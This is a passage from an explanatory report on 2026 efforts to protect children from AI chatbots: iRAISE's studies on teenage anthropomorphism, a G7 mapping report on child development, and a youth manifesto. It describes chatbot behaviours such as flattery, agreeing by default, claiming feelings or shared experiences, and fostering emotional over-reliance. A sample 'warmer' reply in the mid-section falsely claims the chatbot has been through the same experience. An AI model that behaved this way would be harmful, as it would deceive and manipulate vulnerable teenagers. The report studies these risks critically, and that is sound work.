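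These safeguards address a well-known danger of company funding, that unwelcome results go unpublished. The Call to Action has no such safeguards. But a funder can also influence research through the choice of questions, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who will choose them or whether it will share data on how children use ChatGPT. In the same announcement, OpenAI supported "strong, enforceable protections" in law, so it may disagree with 5Rights less about whether to legislate than about who tests a product and whether it must pass before release.

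Everyone.AI's connection to the Charter is indirect. The Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026) announced in June that iRAISE's work would inform discussions at the November conference. No source found so far credits Everyone.AI with helping to write the Charter, and OpenAI named neither Everyone.AI nor iRAISE when it announced its $2 million.

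## The 2026 studies and the youth manifesto

iRAISE has worked since 2025 on measuring tools of the kind that OpenAI promised to fund. The coalition's first report, on teenagers and chatbots, came out around the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. A second, on child development, followed in May, and a manifesto by 95 young people in June. Cerioli led both reports.

### Why a chatbot seems like a person

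Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli explains it with a theory that the psychologist Nicholas Epley and two colleagues published in 2007. According to the theory, people anthropomorphize because they know more about humans than about anything else and apply that knowledge first, because they want to make sense of whatever they are dealing with, and because they want company. A chatbot encourages this because it talks, its workings are hard to understand and it always answers.

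Teenagers can know that a chatbot is not a person and still feel as though it is one. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey by Internet Matters in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions, the figure was 50%.

She calls the result a parasocial relationship, the one-sided attachment that the Call to Action lists among AI's dangers. The usual example is a fan's attachment to a singer. The term fits chatbots imperfectly, because a singer does not know the fan exists, while a chatbot replies and may recall what the user told it last week. Findings about fans and celebrities may not apply to chatbots for this reason. But a chatbot still has nothing at stake in the friendship, and a teenager never has to make up with it after a quarrel.

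### Why teenagers may be more exposed

Adolescents turn from their parents towards their peers and become more sensitive to approval. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that they learn social skills partly through friction. When a joke unexpectedly falls flat, the teenager tries something else next time. Psychologists call the mismatch between the expected and actual reaction a prediction error. A chatbot tuned to be agreeable produces few of these errors, so a teenager who confides mainly in a chatbot gets less correction.

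The evidence for this is good on how adolescents learn but limited on how chatbots affect them. In one study Neugnot-Cerioli cites, by Kim, Xie and Yang, adolescents rated chatbots with a more personal style as more human. Those with more stress and weaker relationships with family and friends were especially drawn to them. This shows who finds such chatbots appealing, but not that the chatbots do harm. Kirk and colleagues came closer to showing harm in a four-week experiment with adults, in which more personal AI replies increased signs of attachment. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that her report does not prove any long-term effect on teenagers.

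She also sees benefits. A shy teenager can rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with a friend.

### What the report would change

Developers cannot change how adolescents develop, but they can change how a model behaves. The report sorts the behaviours that matter into three families:

- anthropomorphic cues, such as claims to have feelings or bodily sensations;
- interactional cues, meaning how the chatbot talks, including jokes and flattery;
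- relational cues, such as calling itself a friend.

By June, Cerioli was describing 15 behaviours in these families, with thresholds set by experts for when each becomes high-risk. She treats each behaviour as a scale because some warmth can be useful.

Besides the bans on romantic role-play and on language that discourages a teenager from leaving, participants in the iRAISE Lab agreed on five other limits for users under 18. A chatbot should not:

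- encourage emotional over-reliance, for example by suggesting that only it understands the user;
- leave any doubt that it is not human;
- agree with the user by default;
- give bold advice when it knows little about the situation;
- respond weakly to talk of self-harm, where it should direct the user to human help.

They left other questions open, including whether a chatbot may say "I want to help" and whether the limits should cover general-purpose chatbots as well as those made for teenagers. The second question matters more, because most teenagers who use AI use general-purpose products.

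One example from the Lab shows what a change would look like. A teenager writes that she has had a fight with her best friend, who gets jealous when she talks to other people. In the more intense reply, the chatbot says it is sorry, claims to have gone through the same thing at her age and adds, "I'm here with you." It suggests some calm words to use with the friend, then asks the teenager to report back so that they can plan her next message together. The toned-down reply keeps the suggested words but drops the sympathy and the false claim to have been through the same thing. It ends by advising her to talk to a trusted adult if she feels stuck.

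Neugnot-Cerioli presents this as the same advice in two styles and writes that both replies point towards trusted support. However, the warmer reply, as printed, never mentions an adult. Participants who judged it riskier may have been reacting to the missing advice as well as the tone. The participants had also written the replies themselves, and the report describes no test of them on teenagers. The example explains the idea well, but it cannot show how much difference the change would make. The cooler reply also has a drawback, since it does not acknowledge that the fight hurt.

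### Abécassis's case for auditable metrics

The Paris Peace Forum and Everyone.AI presented the report in New Delhi at a panel called "Unlocking the Future: A pact between tech giants and the next generation". Stuart Russell opened the panel, and Cerioli, Seret and Abécassis spoke. Abécassis made his argument for metrics at a separate Franco-Indian session. The Week's *RUSH 2026* (2026) lists him as a keynote speaker there but does not include his remarks, so the only account of them comes from his employer.

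According to the Paris Peace Forum, he argued that humans are "hardwired" to see conversational systems as people, and that developers must therefore build safety into the models' behaviour. If teenagers respond to social cues whatever they know about AI, warnings and lessons can protect them only partly. But developers can reduce the cues, and outsiders can count them. With agreed measures, a regulator could compare two chatbots, or check whether an update had made one of them clingier.

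"Hardwired" is a little too strong. In the theory Neugnot-Cerioli uses, the tendency varies with what people know and how much they want company, so a lonely teenager may respond more strongly to the same reply. A threshold that suits the average user could leave that teenager poorly protected.

At the same session, Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry doubted that regulation alone would work in a country with hundreds of millions of mobile users, The Week reported. He suggested that parents choose the algorithm their children get. But parents would need some way to compare the options, so his proposal also depends on measurement.

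A harder problem with rating replies is that the most worrying behaviour may be the child's. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) classifies the risks covered by other child-safety schemes. One scheme, KORA, has a category for dependency and lost mental effort, but even that category concerns the model's output. Strong attachment can also be concentrated in a few conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which studied conversations with AI companions, found 27 expressions of distress about attachment in just two transcripts. An auditor who scored single replies to standard prompts would probably miss conversations like those.

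### The mapping report

At the Franco-Indian session, Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI, asked scientists to contribute to France's G7 work on AI and children. Cerioli and Daniel Hipp responded with *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development*. Hipp works for Children and Screens, an American institute that studies children and digital media. Children and Screens (2026) announced a launch webinar for 21 May, and Cerioli's and Hipp's organisations presented the report again in Paris on 15 June, at an event under the label of France's G7 presidency. The report was a submission to the G7, so Children and Screens overstated its status by billing it as "an official G7 report". The presidency's label does not mean that the seven governments adopted it.

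The report covers ages 0 to 17, a more conventional range than Everyone.AI's own 0 to 25. Cerioli and Hipp divided childhood into four periods and looked at how children use generative AI in each. They then considered whether each use supports or replaces the abilities a child is building at that age. Active for Life's *What parents should know about generative AI and child development* summarises their findings for the first three periods.

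From birth to three, the benefits of AI are mostly indirect. A sleep tracker or parenting assistant may help adults respond to a baby, but it can also distract them from the baby or interfere with their interaction. Children form their first attachments and begin to speak during these years.

For children aged three to six, AI might support language and play if an adult guides its use. Children of this age readily believe that a voice or character has a mind, and they are still learning to tell fiction from reality, so a fluent and affectionate machine can easily mislead them. They may also play with it instead of with real people.

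Children aged six to twelve use AI for homework, games and creative projects. The effects depend largely on a product's design and default settings, because the features that make it useful can also reduce a child's effort, weaken self-control and take time away from friends. AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026) quotes the report's warning of "social replacement and emotional dependency" among teenagers.

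Cerioli and Hipp ask G7 countries to adopt AI policies tailored to these stages. The request is sensible and needs little new evidence about AI, since a four-year-old and a 16-year-old plainly differ. Deciding what to allow at each stage is much harder and would require evidence of AI's effects.

### Figures on use and evidence of effects

The Paris Peace Forum highlighted eight key findings from the report, and all of them concern how widely children and young people use AI or learning apps. None measures development. They include:

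- 63.8% of people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union had used generative AI by 2025;
- 66.5% of those aged 13 to 18 in the United Kingdom were using it in 2025, and the share of them who did so weekly had risen from 31.1% to 45.6% in a year;
- 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use it for mental health advice.

The European figure is a poor match for a report on children, because only the 16- and 17-year-olds in that group are under 18. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026) cites a more suitable study of over 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in the European Union, 72% of whom had used generative AI in the previous month.

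Figures on emotional use vary widely with the question asked and the country. According to the Forum's list, nearly three in four American teenagers use AI for advice, emotional support or sensitive questions. UNICEF (2026) found, in data from ten countries, that about one child in ten turned to AI for advice on things that worried them. A teenager who asks a chatbot about acne might be counted in the first figure but not the second.

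Some of the best evidence of an effect comes from an experiment that Neugnot-Cerioli cites in the first report. High school students did better at maths while they practised with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Once they lost access, those who had used an ordinary chat interface did worse, while those who had used a version that gave hints largely avoided the problem. This supports her view that design matters, but the experiment concerns maths and cannot settle whether AI companions weaken friendships.

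### How much of a consensus?

The mapping report's subtitle refers to an "emerging scientific consensus on anticipated benefits and risks". The word "anticipated" matters because experts can agree on what is likely before anyone has measured it.

According to OpenAI's transcript, Cerioli told the panel that 50 experts had endorsed the report. Children and Screens named two of them, Sonia Livingstone and Irakli Beridze, who heads a UN centre on AI and robotics. Both already had links to iRAISE. Livingstone is one of the coalition's experts and spoke at the Lab, and Beridze spoke on its panel at the Forum in October 2025. Hipp had contributed to the first report. People who already work with a coalition are more likely to endorse its conclusions than randomly chosen researchers, though this doesn't make their judgment wrong.

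The procedure is also unclear. TLC Lab says that the report draws on input from an international network of specialists, and that the lab's own Adam Dubé commented on the text. Neither that account nor the report's other public descriptions mention a vote, a rule for selecting studies or a way to record disagreement. An endorsement shows that an expert was willing to support the finished text, but not which claims the expert was sure of or how many others declined to sign.

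Brookings (2026), a study of AI in education, describes its method more fully. Its researchers consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents and others across 50 countries, reviewed over 400 studies and ran a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions separately, then revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. Brookings concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. Rebecca Winthrop of Brookings told GBH (2026) that children who build their social skills with agreeable chatbots may find it uncomfortable when somebody disagrees with them. This is close to Neugnot-Cerioli's argument about friction, though the study's concern about this came largely from survey responses.

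Other experts have reached milder or harsher conclusions. SRCD (2026), a society of child development researchers, wrote in an April briefing that children can learn from AI tutors, especially when the tutors supplement human teaching. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that doctors and education experts had called for a moratorium on AI in schools. Specialists seem to agree fairly well on which risks are plausible, but much less on how large they are or what to do about them.

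None of the public descriptions gives the number of studies behind the mapping report that followed children over time. Few can have tracked the use of tools like ChatGPT for long, because ChatGPT was only three and a half years old when the report came out. In the first report, Neugnot-Cerioli described the research on teenagers as short-term and often dependent on surveys. In one typical study, Ward and co-authors surveyed 487 adolescents and found that those who used AI more saw humans as less unique, but the survey cannot show which came first.

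Independent researchers describe the same gap. The University of Brescia's *ACME*, a research project on children aged 8 to 14, calls evidence on how chatbot tutoring affects cognitive development "sparse and anecdotal". It plans to study more than 180 Italian students and compare four kinds of chatbot, including one that just gives answers and one that asks guiding questions. This comparison could test part of what Cerioli and Hipp anticipate. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review from October, cites a call for more long-term research and identifies 36 risks to young people, five of which have no known countermeasure.

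### The Youth Manifesto

iRAISE launched the manifesto at the 15 June event, as a text and a video. Its 95 authors came from 19 countries, an average of five each. The organisers have not explained in their announcements how they chose them. Young people were already working on it by May, when some of them were due to speak at the launch webinar for the mapping report.

The youth manifesto calls on "world leaders to protect our education, mental health and social well-being", according to AFP. It also calls for young people to have a say in the rules. It says safeguards "cannot be left solely to the companies developing these tools", or to adults who did not grow up with AI. These aims are broad, and press coverage mentions no specific law or product change that the manifesto calls for.

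A group of 95 can raise points that adults overlook, but without a known selection method it cannot speak for young people in general. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* presents a statement that draws on group discussions and a survey of nearly 54,000 children and young people in 184 countries. The survey brings in many more views, but its size does not guarantee a representative sample either.

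The event gave the authors access to powerful people. Le Hénanff and Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, were on the programme. But *G7, AI and Children* (2026) lists no young people on the panel, which Seret moderated. It lists the panellists as Chris Lehane of OpenAI, Olivier Esper of Google, a UNICEF specialist and the president of the Human Technology Foundation, which co-organised the event.

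The reported reactions were general. El Haïry said that governments could not improvise a response to something so deeply rooted in children's lives. At OpenAI's event the same day, Lehane defended teaching children to use AI, saying, "You can't do literacy by banning books." No company is known to have committed to anything in response to the manifesto.

Two days later, on 17 June, the G7 leaders and partner countries issued a declaration on protecting minors online. It calls for protective default settings, age checks and evidence-based policy on the risks of conversational AI, according to New Kerala's *G7 and Global Partners Launch Roadmap to Secure Digital Space for Minors* (2026). That overlaps with what iRAISE wanted, but the manifesto probably came too late to have much influence. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports that digital ministers had already agreed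 common principles on 29 May, eight days after the launch of the mapping report. France probably had more to do with the overlap, since it had made child protection a priority of its presidency and had asked for the scientific contributions.

The declaration is also not binding, because the G7 is not a forum for making legally binding rules (G7 Research Group, 2026). Leanda Barrington-Leach of 5Rights still saw an opportunity, telling AFP that child protection was the only area in which the United States could be persuaded to accept oversight of AI.
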